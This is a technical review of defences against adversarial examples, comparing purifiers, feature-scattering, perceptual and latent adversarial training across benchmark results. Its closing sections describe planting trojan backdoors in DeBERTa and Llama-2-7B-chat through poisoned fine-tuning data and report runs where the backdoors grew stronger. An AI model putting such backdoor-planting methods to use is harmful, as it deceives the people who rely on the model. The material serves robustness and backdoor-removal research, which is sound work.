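On Zhou and colleagues' class activation denoiser, 20 steps of PGD with BPDA caused a 51.3% error rate. With the true gradient, PGD caused 95.2% and DDN caused 93.2%. Two other denoisers, HGD and APE-GAN, did slightly worse, with error rates of 97% or more, so none of the three offered much protection when the attacker had access to both the denoiser and the classifier.

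Naseer and colleagues also tested an attacker with less access, who knows how they trained NRP and has the same training images but doesn't have the finished network. This attacker trains a purifier of a different design, puts it in front of a ResNet-152, and attacks the pair with BPDA and translation-invariant DIM. The resulting images fooled an NRP-protected Inception v3 about 29% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary attack on the unprotected model.

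The local copy hardly helped the attacker. Against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 with NRP, the attack succeeded 16.1% or 18.8% of the time, depending on the copy's design, compared with 17.8% without a copy. It seems more likely that ten steps with an approximate gradient made poor use of the attacker's knowledge of NRP than that such knowledge is useless, given how much the true gradient improved the attack on the class activation denoiser.

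In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, having a local copy helped the attacker a lot. They attacked a sister version of their denoiser using its true gradient, and the resulting images caused a 56.8% error rate on the original, compared with 12.8% for ordinary PGD. Their attacker also had the exact classifier behind the denoiser, which made the task easier than the one in the NRP test.

Naseer and colleagues also tested NRP against an attacker who has access to it. For this test, they randomised NRP by adding noise to every image before purifying it. A ResNet-152 defended this way scored 73.5% on clean ImageNet images and 63.0% under PGD at 16/255. A ResNet-152 trained with feature denoising, a form of adversarial training, scored 65.3% and 55.7%.

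This attack was weak because it took only ten steps, relied on BPDA, and aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. An attacker who expects random noise would normally average the gradient over many noise samples. NRP's developers acknowledge that an attacker who has the weights of both networks can get past it when no noise is added.

Even simple preprocessing can look strong when the attack isn't designed to counter it. In the ImageNet comparison by Liu and colleagues, Gaussian blur gave 60.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 40.6%. Blurring is not a better defence than adversarial training, because the attack almost certainly targeted only the classifier, so the blur disrupted a perturbation that wasn't designed to withstand it.

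### NRP in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues included NRP among the defences in their benchmark of transfer attacks, which don't use the purifier's gradient. The attack success rates they report include images that the defended classifier would misclassify even without an attack, so interpreting them fairly requires knowing each defence's error rate on clean images.

Clean error rates from other sources are only a rough guide. Liu and colleagues list adversarially trained ResNet-50s that misclassify between 31% and 44% of clean ImageNet photographs. For DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, the figure is 32%. But in the benchmark, I-FGSM succeeded only 8.7% of the time against DiffPure, so the benchmark's 1,000 images must be much easier for DiffPure.

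The benchmark's results give a better estimate of the clean error. Attacks rarely make a classifier more accurate, so the lowest success rate of any untargeted attack is an approximate upper limit on that error. The table's last row gives this limit. All figures are percentages. GRA is an output-loss attack that averages gradients from points near the image, and LTP trains a generator to maximise feature distortion.

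| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| GRA | 49.7 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| LTP | 41.1 | 97.3 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| Basic ensemble attack on four models | 43.4 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 20.6 |
| Lowest for any attack | 38.4 | 1.4 | 15.3 | under 9 |

After subtracting these limits, MI-FGSM caused at least 43 percentage points of additional error with NRP, compared with about 2 with adversarial training and 4 with DiffPure. GRA caused at least 60 points with NRP, 11 with adversarial training and 32 with DiffPure. NRP's limit of 15.3% comes from a single unusually low result, and the next lowest is 27.7%. Subtracting 27.7% instead still leaves at least 31 points for MI-FGSM, so NRP remains the weakest of the three defenses.

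The contrast with the 2020 results is hard to explain. In 2020, MI-FGSM on an ensemble of four networks fooled the NRP-protected classifier 10.1% of the time, while the benchmark's basic ensemble attack succeeded 93.8% of the time. CDA left accuracy at 96.0% in 2020 but succeeded 70.8% of the time in the benchmark. NRP had also resisted MI-FGSM much better than HGD did, but in the benchmark HGD resisted it much better than NRP.

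The classifier behind the purifier may partly explain this. The one used in 2020 had already been through ensemble adversarial training, which helps against transferred examples. If the benchmark used an ordinary classifier that was also one of the four source models, the ensemble attack would have been much closer to a direct attack. But an ordinary Inception v3 behind NRP had also held up fairly well in 2020, so the classifier's training probably isn't the whole explanation. The source models and image sizes also differed.

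In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences, including NRP. They concluded that a defence can overfit to attacks whose images resemble those used to build it, which suggests a more general reason why defences perform worse than expected. Their main example is DiffPure, which had beaten adversarial training in its original white-box tests but was vulnerable to some transfer attacks.

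Training on SSP examples doesn't seem to have given NRP any special protection against feature-space attacks, let alone other kinds. LTP has essentially the same objective as SSP, yet it fooled the NRP-protected classifier 69.8% of the time, more often than MI-FGSM did. NRP resisted LTP better than HGD did, but it had a similar advantage over HGD against CDA, whose generator trains on a classifier's output. These results also suggest that overfitting to SSP isn't NRP's main problem, since that should still leave it able to cope well with other attacks that distort features.

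## Training the classifier on feature-space examples

A researcher can also train the classifier itself on feature-space examples instead of adding a purifier. Zhang and Wang did this in 2019 with a method called feature scattering. Their network appeared far more robust under PGD than one from standard adversarial training, but it was less robust under a stronger test.

### How feature scattering works

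Feature scattering processes one batch of labelled images at a time:

1. Move every pixel of every image to a random value within the budget $\epsilon$.
2. Run the clean and perturbed batches through the network being trained, as far as the input to the softmax, and compute the transport distance $D$ between the two sets of features.
3. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the perturbed pixels, move each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the result to the budget.
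4. Compute the classification loss of the perturbed images with their true labels, and update the network's weights to reduce it.

Zhang and Wang ran steps 2 and 3 once per batch, although an attack could repeat them. The standard adversarial training in their comparison took seven attack steps per batch. Their method needed about half as many backward passes in total, even though they trained for twice as many epochs (passes through the training set).

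They also used label smoothing, which proved important. Normally the training target gives the true class a probability of 1. With their smoothing of 0.5, the true class gets about half and the other classes share the rest. On CIFAR-10, the loss is then lowest when the true class's score is a little over 2 points above the others, and any larger lead increases the loss.

### Why this is a bilevel problem

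In standard adversarial training, the attack maximises the same loss that training then minimises. Feature scattering uses a different objective for each:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x'_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \{x'_1,\dots,x'_n\}=\arg\max_{\|x'_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_\theta$$

This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem contains another. A min-max problem is the special case in which the inner problem maximises the loss that the outer problem minimises.

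With feature scattering, the training loss can be low even though the attack could have produced an image that still fools the network. Suppose the attack could turn an image into either A or B. Image A changes the feature distance by 0.4 and has a classification loss of 0.3. Image B changes it by 0.3 and has a loss of 2. Feature scattering trains on A because it changes the feature distance more, while a perfect output-loss attack would have found B, which still fools the network.

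The weight update also treats the perturbed images as fixed. This is reasonable in a min-max problem, because the attack has already picked the images with the highest loss. In feature scattering, a small change in the weights can make the attack switch from A to B, causing a jump in the loss that the update did not account for.

Zhang and Wang see the separate objective as an advantage because it stops the perturbations from crowding towards the current decision boundary. They may be right that this gives more varied training data. But their training loss doesn't measure robustness, so the method can only be judged by how well the trained network withstands strong attacks.

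### The original results

Zhang and Wang trained a large residual network, WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent. "CW" is PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, the highest wrong class's score minus the true class's score. Bilateral training, an earlier method, perturbs the labels as well as the images.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 20 steps | CW, 100 steps |
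|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard adversarial | 85.7 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Bilateral | 91.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |

The feature-scattering network's lead of 25.6 percentage points under 20-step PGD shrank when the attack used the CW loss instead of the usual one. Its accuracy fell by 8 points, while the standard network's did not fall. The original lead would have been a very large advance, especially since the feature-scattering network also had higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same change in loss lowered the feature-scattering network's accuracy from 47.2% to 34.6%, while the standard network's went from 22.6% to 23.2%. The usual loss therefore seems to have been poorly suited to attacking the feature-scattering network.

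The results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, are another reason for caution. The accuracy of the network trained on feature-space examples fell from 62.9% under 20-step PGD to 52.0% under 100 steps, while the standard network's fell from 47.9% to 46.0%. The lead shrank from 15 points to 6, and the tests stopped before accuracy had clearly levelled off.

Zhang and Wang checked for gradient masking by transferring examples from other networks. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 89.0% of the examples from an undefended network and 81.6% of those from a second feature-scattering network. The transferred examples did less damage than white-box ones, as expected when a network's gradients are useful to an attacker. However, a network with masked gradients can also pass this check if the transferred examples are even less effective than a white-box attack hampered by the masking.

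### What the ablations compare

Zhang and Wang then varied only how they perturbed the training images. The attacks in the last three rows of the table below all maximise feature distance and differ only in how they match clean and perturbed images: one-to-one, uniformly across the batch or by transport.

| Training perturbation | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
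| Random | 95.3 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| Label-based | 86.9 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Features, one-to-one | 87.4 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Features, uniform | 90.0 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| Features, transport | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

Label-based perturbations already gave 56.0% accuracy, 11 points above standard adversarial training. This version does not use feature space, so the gain must come from something else, likely label smoothing and the longer training.

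Replacing the label with a one-to-one feature distance added only 1.5 points under 20-step PGD and 0.3 under 100-step CW. Transport accounted for nearly all of the remaining gain, adding another 13 points under PGD and 10 under CW.

The network trained on random noise kept 29.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while ordinary training gave 0%. The noise-trained network's accuracy was more than 11 points lower under 100-step PGD. This suggests that something in the shared settings made PGD less effective, even without adversarial training examples.

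Zhang and Wang attribute the benefit of transport to its use of the relations between images. Transport may also help by producing easier training examples. The plan can match a perturbed image with another clean image of the same class, so the attack may push that image in a less harmful direction. The higher clean accuracy, 90.0% compared with 87.4% for one-to-one matching, is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

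### The result under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included the released feature-scattering network in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They attacked it and a network from standard adversarial training at the same budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 89.98% |
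| APGD on the usual loss | 44.75% | 64.42% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 53.10% | 59.12% |
| APGD on the logits ratio, untargeted | 46.03% | 48.96% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 38.48% |
| APGD on the logits ratio, targeted | 44.28% | 37.29% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 36.64% |

AutoAttack combines all of these except the untargeted logits-ratio attack. With the usual loss, feature scattering still appeared to be almost 20 points better. The targeted attacks, which aim at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, reversed the order.

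Square Attack also beat APGD on the usual loss against the feature-scattering network, a standard sign of gradient masking, but not against the standard network.

The robust accuracy of 36.64% is 24 points below the 60.6% that Zhang and Wang reported under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10. The standard network was 3 points below its published figure. The two networks differ in depth (28 and 34 layers), so the 7-point deficit does not precisely measure the difference between the training methods. But the original claim of a large advantage over standard adversarial training does not hold in this test.

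The feature-scattering network still has some smaller advantages. It is almost 3 points more accurate on clean images, and it is more robust than two released bilateral networks, which kept 29.4% and 26.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. It also takes fairly little compute to train. However, Croce and Hein tested networks from two other methods designed to reduce the compute that adversarial training needs, and those kept 43.2% and 41.5%.

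The ranking of the matching rules is now uncertain, because transport's 10-point lead is too small to trust when the transport network's own score fell by 24 points. Croce and Hein's tables list only one feature-scattering network and none of the ablation versions. The one-to-one version would have to lose 14 points from its accuracy under 100-step CW to fall below 36.6%, which it might well do, since it used the same label smoothing.

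### Why PGD gave the wrong answer

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. An attack can succeed either by lowering the true class's score or by raising a wrong one. When the gradients of these two scores point in different directions, the larger gradient determines the attack's direction, which may lead away from any adversarial example.

They illustrate this with a classifier of a single number. Here is a similar example with invented scores, in which the attack starts at 0 and can move at most 2 in either direction:

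| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class's score | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong class's score | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong minus true | 1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The attack succeeds only where the difference in the last row is positive. Moving right from position 0 raises the difference from −1.5 to −1, but then it stops improving, and the classifier is still correct. Moving left lowers the difference at first but reaches an adversarial example at position −2. An attack that raised only the wrong class's score, ignoring the true class's, would move left and succeed.

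Ma and colleagues found this pattern in the released feature-scattering network. With 20 steps of PGD, raising only the highest wrong score fooled the network more often than maximising the difference between that score and the correct class's score. On a network from standard adversarial training, raising only the wrong score made the attack weaker, as expected. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack may have succeeded for a related reason, since aiming at nine different classes gives the search nine directions to try.

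Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as a major cause of the imbalance. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) agrees that smoothing can lead gradient-based attacks to poor local solutions, and concludes that it gives no real or stable robustness. But the paper objects that Ma and colleagues don't explain how smoothing produces the imbalance. The mechanism is therefore unclear, though the results with random noise also suggest that smoothing is a cause.

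### A test in speaker recognition

Feature scattering was a weaker defence than PGD training in an independent test on speech, even against ordinary PGD attacks. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained networks to identify 251 speakers from LibriSpeech recordings. Each defence below used ten attack steps in training, and each test attack used 40. The figures are accuracies in percent.

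| Training | Clean | PGD | CW | Feature-scattering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.30 | 75.55 | 75.34 | 96.35 |
| Feature scattering | 96.12 | 53.19 | 32.54 | 96.47 |
| Hybrid | 97.68 | 78.84 | 78.52 | 96.67 |

The network trained with PGD resisted the feature-scattering attack almost as well as the network trained on that attack. Under PGD, the network trained on feature scattering fell further behind the PGD-trained one. In this test, training on the output loss generalised better to an unseen attack than training on feature distance.

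Pal and colleagues suggest that the transport distance pushes an example towards an unspecified class and does not directly widen the margin between classes. Their listed settings do not include label smoothing, which may be why feature scattering had no apparent advantage here. The different data and architecture could also have contributed.

Their hybrid attack maximises the sum of the classification loss, the feature-scattering distance and a margin loss. Training on it beat PGD training by about 3 points. Adding feature distance to an output-loss attack may therefore help, although the margin loss could account for some of the gain. The lead was also measured with PGD and CW, which are weaker tests than AutoAttack, so it should be treated with the same caution as the original CIFAR-10 results.

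### Stylized adversarial training

Another way to combine feature and output objectives is to pull an image towards a particular image of another class. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, pick a random target image $x_t$ with a different label $y_t$, and perturb the training image to reduce three losses:

$$\alpha\,\|G(x')-G(x_t)\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|\phi(x')-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,L(f(x'),y_t)$$

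The first term copies the target's style. $G$ is the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active together, regardless of position. The second term copies the target's features position by position, and the third makes the classifier more likely to give the target's label.

The attack takes one step of size $\epsilon$. It needs no random start, because the clean image's features already differ from the target's. Unlike SSP, it needs labels and moves the features towards the target's.

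Training then minimises the classification loss on the perturbed image plus a margin loss:

$$\max\big\{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|+m,\;0\big\}$$

This loss is zero when the clean image's features are closer to those of its perturbed version than to the target's by at least $m$. For example, if the distance to the perturbed version is 2, the distance to the target is 5 and $m$ is 1, the loss is zero. If the first distance grows to 4.5, the loss is 0.5. The method therefore disturbs features to create an example and trains the network to undo the disturbance.

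The published results on CIFAR-10 are even higher than those for feature scattering. With a WideResNet and a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 93.3% on clean images, 80.7% under 20-step PGD and 78.2% under 1,000-step PGD. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, scored 84.9%, 56.6% and 56.4% respectively at its most robust setting.

It is encouraging that the network of Naseer and colleagues held up for 1,000 steps, but more steps do not help an attack that follows the wrong gradient. They also used label smoothing and a one-step training attack, as Zhang and Wang did. Under 100-step CW, their network's accuracy fell to 71.8%, almost 9 points below its score under 20-step PGD, compared with a gap of about 3 points for TRADES. These similarities to feature scattering make it risky to treat the published figures as the network's true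 robustness. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a TRADES network, its accuracy was still 53.1%, so TRADES had much less accuracy to lose under a better test.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses hidden features to decide which images the attack may produce. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the pixel budget in standard adversarial training with a limit on LPIPS, the distance based on normalised features from several layers:

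$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x')\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

PAT's attack limits the change in features and maximises an output loss, which requires the true label. Feature scattering and SSP instead maximise the change in features and limit the change in pixels. PAT is also a min-max problem, at least in its ideal form.

One of the attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues use for testing makes the contrast precise. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the LPIPS features. For a small step $\delta$, the attack maximises $g\cdot\delta$ subject to $\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$. The solution is

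$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top(J^\top J)^{-1}g}}$$

if $J^\top J$ is invertible. In the earlier two-pixel network, whose features are $(2x_1,x_2)$, $J^\top J$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. If both pixels affect the loss equally, so that $g=(1,1)$, a step with $\eta=0.1$ is about $(0.022,0.089)$. The attack moves the second pixel four times as far, because the features are less sensitive to it. The gradient that SSP follows gives the first pixel four times the weight for the same reason.

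Training uses Fast-LPA, an attack that takes less compute. It subtracts a penalty, $\lambda\max(0,d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x,x')-\epsilon)$, from the loss and raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 as the attack proceeds. Early steps can exceed the limit $\epsilon$, and the growing penalty pulls later steps back towards it. The features used to compute the distance can come from the network being trained or from a fixed AlexNet. In the first case, the distance measure changes during training, so the same $\epsilon$ can allow different images.

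### Accuracy under unseen attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using five attacks. One limits the change to each pixel (to 4/255), and another limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The other three perturb the image's JPEG form, warp the image, or recolour it. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks. All figures are accuracies in percent.

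| Training | Clean | Per pixel | Euclidean | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Per-pixel adversarial | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean adversarial | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

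PAT more than doubled the accuracy under all five attacks without training on any of them. The evidence is stronger than in the original feature-scattering tests, because Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for the per-pixel and Euclidean attacks.

The advantage comes almost entirely from the warping and recolouring attacks. Against the other three, PAT with AlexNet features did about as well as Euclidean training. PAT is still a useful defence, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works. The result also fits the reason for using LPIPS, which gives roughly similar distances to different kinds of barely visible change. A pixel limit large enough to allow warping would also allow very visible noise.

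PAT with AlexNet features gave an accuracy on clean images 13.4 points lower than ordinary training did, but slightly higher than Euclidean adversarial training did. The drop from ordinary training was larger on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 94.8% after ordinary training, 85.0% after Euclidean training, 82.4% after PAT with the network's own features and 71.6% after PAT with AlexNet features.

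Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images by attacking only the training images that the network already classified correctly. For the CIFAR-10 network with its own features, attacking every image instead lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5%, but raised accuracy under all four test attacks combined from 21.9% to 26.8%.

### How much depends on the size of the limit

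PAT's protection depends strongly on how far the training examples can move. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet features, raising the LPIPS limit from 0.7 to 1 increased accuracy under warping from 33.2% to 64.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 71.6%. With the network's own features, forcing every training example back inside the limit reduced accuracy under the combined attacks from 21.9% to 5.8%, so most of the protection in that case came from examples that overshot it.

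Larger perturbations also explain why PAT with AlexNet features resisted warping on CIFAR-10 better than a network trained on warping itself (64.5% accuracy compared with 53.9%). When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget for the warping-trained network, its accuracy rose to 76.1%.

The test attacks were also not entirely unseen, because Laidlaw and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance of images from all the CIFAR-10 test attacks and used the results to set different limits for the two kinds of features.

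PAT networks are also still easily fooled by images within the set that PAT allows. LPA, a slower and stronger version of the training attack, reduced the accuracy of the two PAT networks on ImageNet-100 to 2.4% and 1.6%. Human participants judged 27% of LPA's images at this strength to be different from the originals, compared with 12% for the Euclidean attack and about 4% for pairs of identical images. Some of LPA's changes are therefore easier to see than those of the other attacks, but most fooled the network without being noticed.

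## Perturbing activations directly during training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations of a hidden layer, rather than the input, while the model trains. LAT has given clear gains on photographs and much smaller ones in text classification, even though latent perturbations rarely transfer between separately trained models. LAT is therefore a good test of the claim that adversarial examples help training because they transfer.

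### The objective and the training loop

Cut the network at layer $n$ as before, so that $f(x)=h(\phi_n(x))$. LAT solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L\big(h(\phi_n(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

This is the min-max problem of standard adversarial training, except that the adversary adds $\delta$ to the activations instead of the pixels. Each batch goes as follows:

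1. Run the clean inputs through the network as far as layer $n$ to get their activations.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation $\delta$ of these activations that raises the classification loss, and pull $\delta$ back whenever its norm exceeds $\epsilon$.
3. Run the perturbed activations through the remaining layers and compute the loss with the true labels.
4. Update the weights on both sides of layer $n$ to reduce this loss.

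The attack in step 2 uses only the layers after $n$, so attacking a late layer takes much less computation than PGD on the pixels.

Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed activations in the batch, to keep the attack out of irrelevant parts of the latent space. They describe a single range for all neurons, so the limit is loose. If one neuron reaches 50 somewhere in the batch, a neuron that normally stays below 1 can also rise to 50, as long as the whole perturbation stays within $\epsilon$.

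Goodfellow and colleagues found that when the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ is fixed, training can enlarge the activations until the perturbation has little effect. A limit that grows with the activations prevents this.

### Activations that no input produces

A hidden layer usually can't take every combination of values. Suppose a layer computes three features from two pixels, $(x_1,\,x_2,\,x_1+x_2)$. The image (0.3, 0.4) has features (0.3, 0.4, 0.7). Adding (0, 0, 0.1) to these features gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.8), which no image can produce, because the third feature always equals the sum of the other two.

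Casper and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage. They want to prepare a model for failures its developers did not foresee, rather than defend it against an attacker who can edit activations. They suggest that a latent perturbation can trigger such a failure without anyone having to find an input that triggers it.

If an unseen attack can move an image's features by at most $r\le\epsilon$, and $h$ correctly classifies every point within $\epsilon$ of the clean features, then the attack must fail, whether it uses fog, warping or anything else. In the example, changing the pixels by (0.1, −0.1) moves the features by (0.1, −0.1, 0), a distance of 0.14, which is within a limit of $\epsilon=0.15$.

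Real training falls well short of this. PGD doesn't check every point, and a limit large enough to cover a strong attack may also include features that belong to another class. The model is also trained on activations that no input can produce, which may reduce its accuracy on real inputs.

### Early work on pixel attacks and clean accuracy

In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) ran the first large experiments, mainly to improve accuracy on clean images. They perturbed many layers at once, using the signs of the gradients stored from the previous batch. This adds almost no computation, since training computes those gradients anyway. AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 56.1% to 59.2%.

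The method improved robustness to pixel attacks as a by-product, but it was not the best way to get that robustness. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. The attack is FGSM at two perturbation budgets.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, 0.02 | FGSM, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 67.5 | 34.7 |
| FGSM on pixels | 88.7 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
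| FGSM on hidden layers | 90.9 | 87.8 | 69.9 |
| Previous batch's gradients on hidden layers | 91.2 | 88.0 | 68.4 |

Perturbing hidden layers gave higher clean accuracy and slightly better results at the smaller budget, but perturbing pixels was clearly better at the larger one. FGSM is a weak test, so these networks may not be robust to a multi-step attack.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* that PGD-trained networks resisted pixel perturbations much better than perturbations of their hidden layers. They then fine-tuned each network for one to five epochs on a weighted sum of the losses under a pixel attack and a latent attack. They limited the size of latent perturbations in proportion to the average change that pixel attacks cause at that layer, so that the limit had some connection to real inputs.

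The next table gives accuracy in percent under 100-step PGD. The middle column is a control in which random Gaussian noise replaced the latent attack.

| Dataset | More PGD training | Random noise in features | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2 | 46.4 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| SVHN | 53.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.0 | 17.3 | 20.1 |
| MNIST | 92.9 | 92.2 | 93.3 |

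The gains are fairly large for so little extra training, and random noise did not produce them. Clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point except on Restricted ImageNet, where it fell by 2 points. The LAT network also did better on CIFAR-10 against transferred examples and two attacks that estimate gradients from queries. These results make gradient masking a less likely explanation for the gains, but the study predates AutoAttack, which has overturned other results based on PGD.

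Kumari and colleagues also turned latent perturbations back into images by searching for pixel changes that produced features close to the perturbed activations. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to 47.5%, nearly the same as PGD did. So an image can sometimes come close enough to a latent perturbation to cause the same kind of error, even if no image matches it exactly.

### Held-out attacks on ImageNet

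Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT protects against kinds of attack that are absent from training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, some of them poisoned to plant eight trojans. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular output when the input contains a trigger. Four triggers were small image patches, and four were natural features that already appear in some photographs.

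They then fine-tuned the network for one epoch on clean photographs in three ways: with pixel perturbations, with latent perturbations, and with random latent perturbations of the same norm. They tested with 18 attacks from the Kaufmann suite, leaving out FGSM and PGD because these resemble the training attacks.

Casper and colleagues used each method to train many versions of the network, with different perturbation limits and amounts of training. They plotted the change in clean accuracy against the change in accuracy under attack, kept the versions that no other version beat on both measures, and computed the area under the resulting trade-off curve. LAT increased this area by 68% more than pixel training did, so if pixel training had added 10 units, LAT would have added 16.8.

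Every network on the combined curve for all three methods was a LAT network. Random perturbations of the same size did worse, so the benefit came from choosing the perturbations adversarially, not just from adding noise to the features.

Pixel training was a weak baseline, though, because it left most networks less robust to the held-out attacks than before fine-tuning. Full adversarial training on pixels had improved a ResNet-50's robustness to the Kaufmann suite, so one epoch of fine-tuning may be too little for pixel training to help. The 68% figure is therefore good evidence about short fine-tuning, but it may overstate LAT's advantage over adversarial training in general.

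For trojans with patch triggers, LAT again improved the area by 68% more than pixel training did. For trojans with natural triggers, the difference was only 1.5%.

The layer they perturbed helps to explain what LAT did. It was the output of the last convolutional block, after which a ResNet-50 has only average pooling and one linear layer. Take the case of two classes, and let $w\cdot z$ be the score of an image with features $z$, positive when the network is right. The worst perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$, so the network stays correct only if

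$$\frac{w\cdot z}{\|w\|}>\epsilon$$

The left side is the distance from the features to the decision boundary. With $w=(3,4)$ and $z=(2,1)$, the score is 10, the length of $w$ is 5 and the distance is 2, so the network withstands any perturbation shorter than 2. LAT therefore encourages a wide margin between classes at this layer. It does not directly limit how far a pixel attack can move the features, so the wider margin helps only if that movement doesn't grow by as much.

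### Smaller gains in text classification

LAT's advantage nearly disappeared in text classification. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and tested it on misleading human-written passages. The comparison method perturbed the embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input, because gradients can't be computed with respect to text. LAT perturbed the third of 24 hidden layers.

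LAT improved the area under the trade-off curve by 1.1% more than training on embedding perturbations did for robustness, and by 1.0% more for removing trojans. LAT did best in the middle of the curve, where clean and robust performance are both fairly high, but other methods also produced some of the best models. The difference may be smaller than that between LAT and pixel training partly because embedding perturbations are already a kind of latent perturbation.

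### Text generation, and triggers that became stronger

In text generation, the better method depended on the data. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts. The desirable texts included eight trojans, each pairing a keyword with a nonsense sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on desirable text only, to see whether it would forget the rest.

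With the BeaverTails dataset, LAT was better than embedding perturbations at making the model forget harmful text but worse at removing the trojans. With Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, LAT was better at removing the same trojans. The forgetting results on that second dataset lay close to a single line for all methods, so models that forgot more undesirable text also forgot more good text. The dataset's "preferred" and "rejected" answers are probably too similar to separate.

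Some training runs made the trojans stronger. At certain settings and stopping points, the model predicted the nonsense sentences better after fine-tuning than before, even though the fine-tuning text contained no triggers. This happened with LAT, embedding perturbations and random latent perturbations, so the perturbations don't have to be adversarial to cause it. This is a serious problem for LAT's intended use, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly tell that the trojan has become stronger.

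### Choosing the layer

The best layer to perturb varies a lot between studies. Casper and colleagues got their best results near the end of a convolutional network but near the start of transformers (layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa and layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2). In Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, robustness rose as the perturbed layer got deeper, then fell for the last few layers. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa started with the layer nearest the input and added deeper ones. Clean accuracy rose from 89.5% when they perturbed only the shallowest layer to 91.3% when they perturbed all of them.

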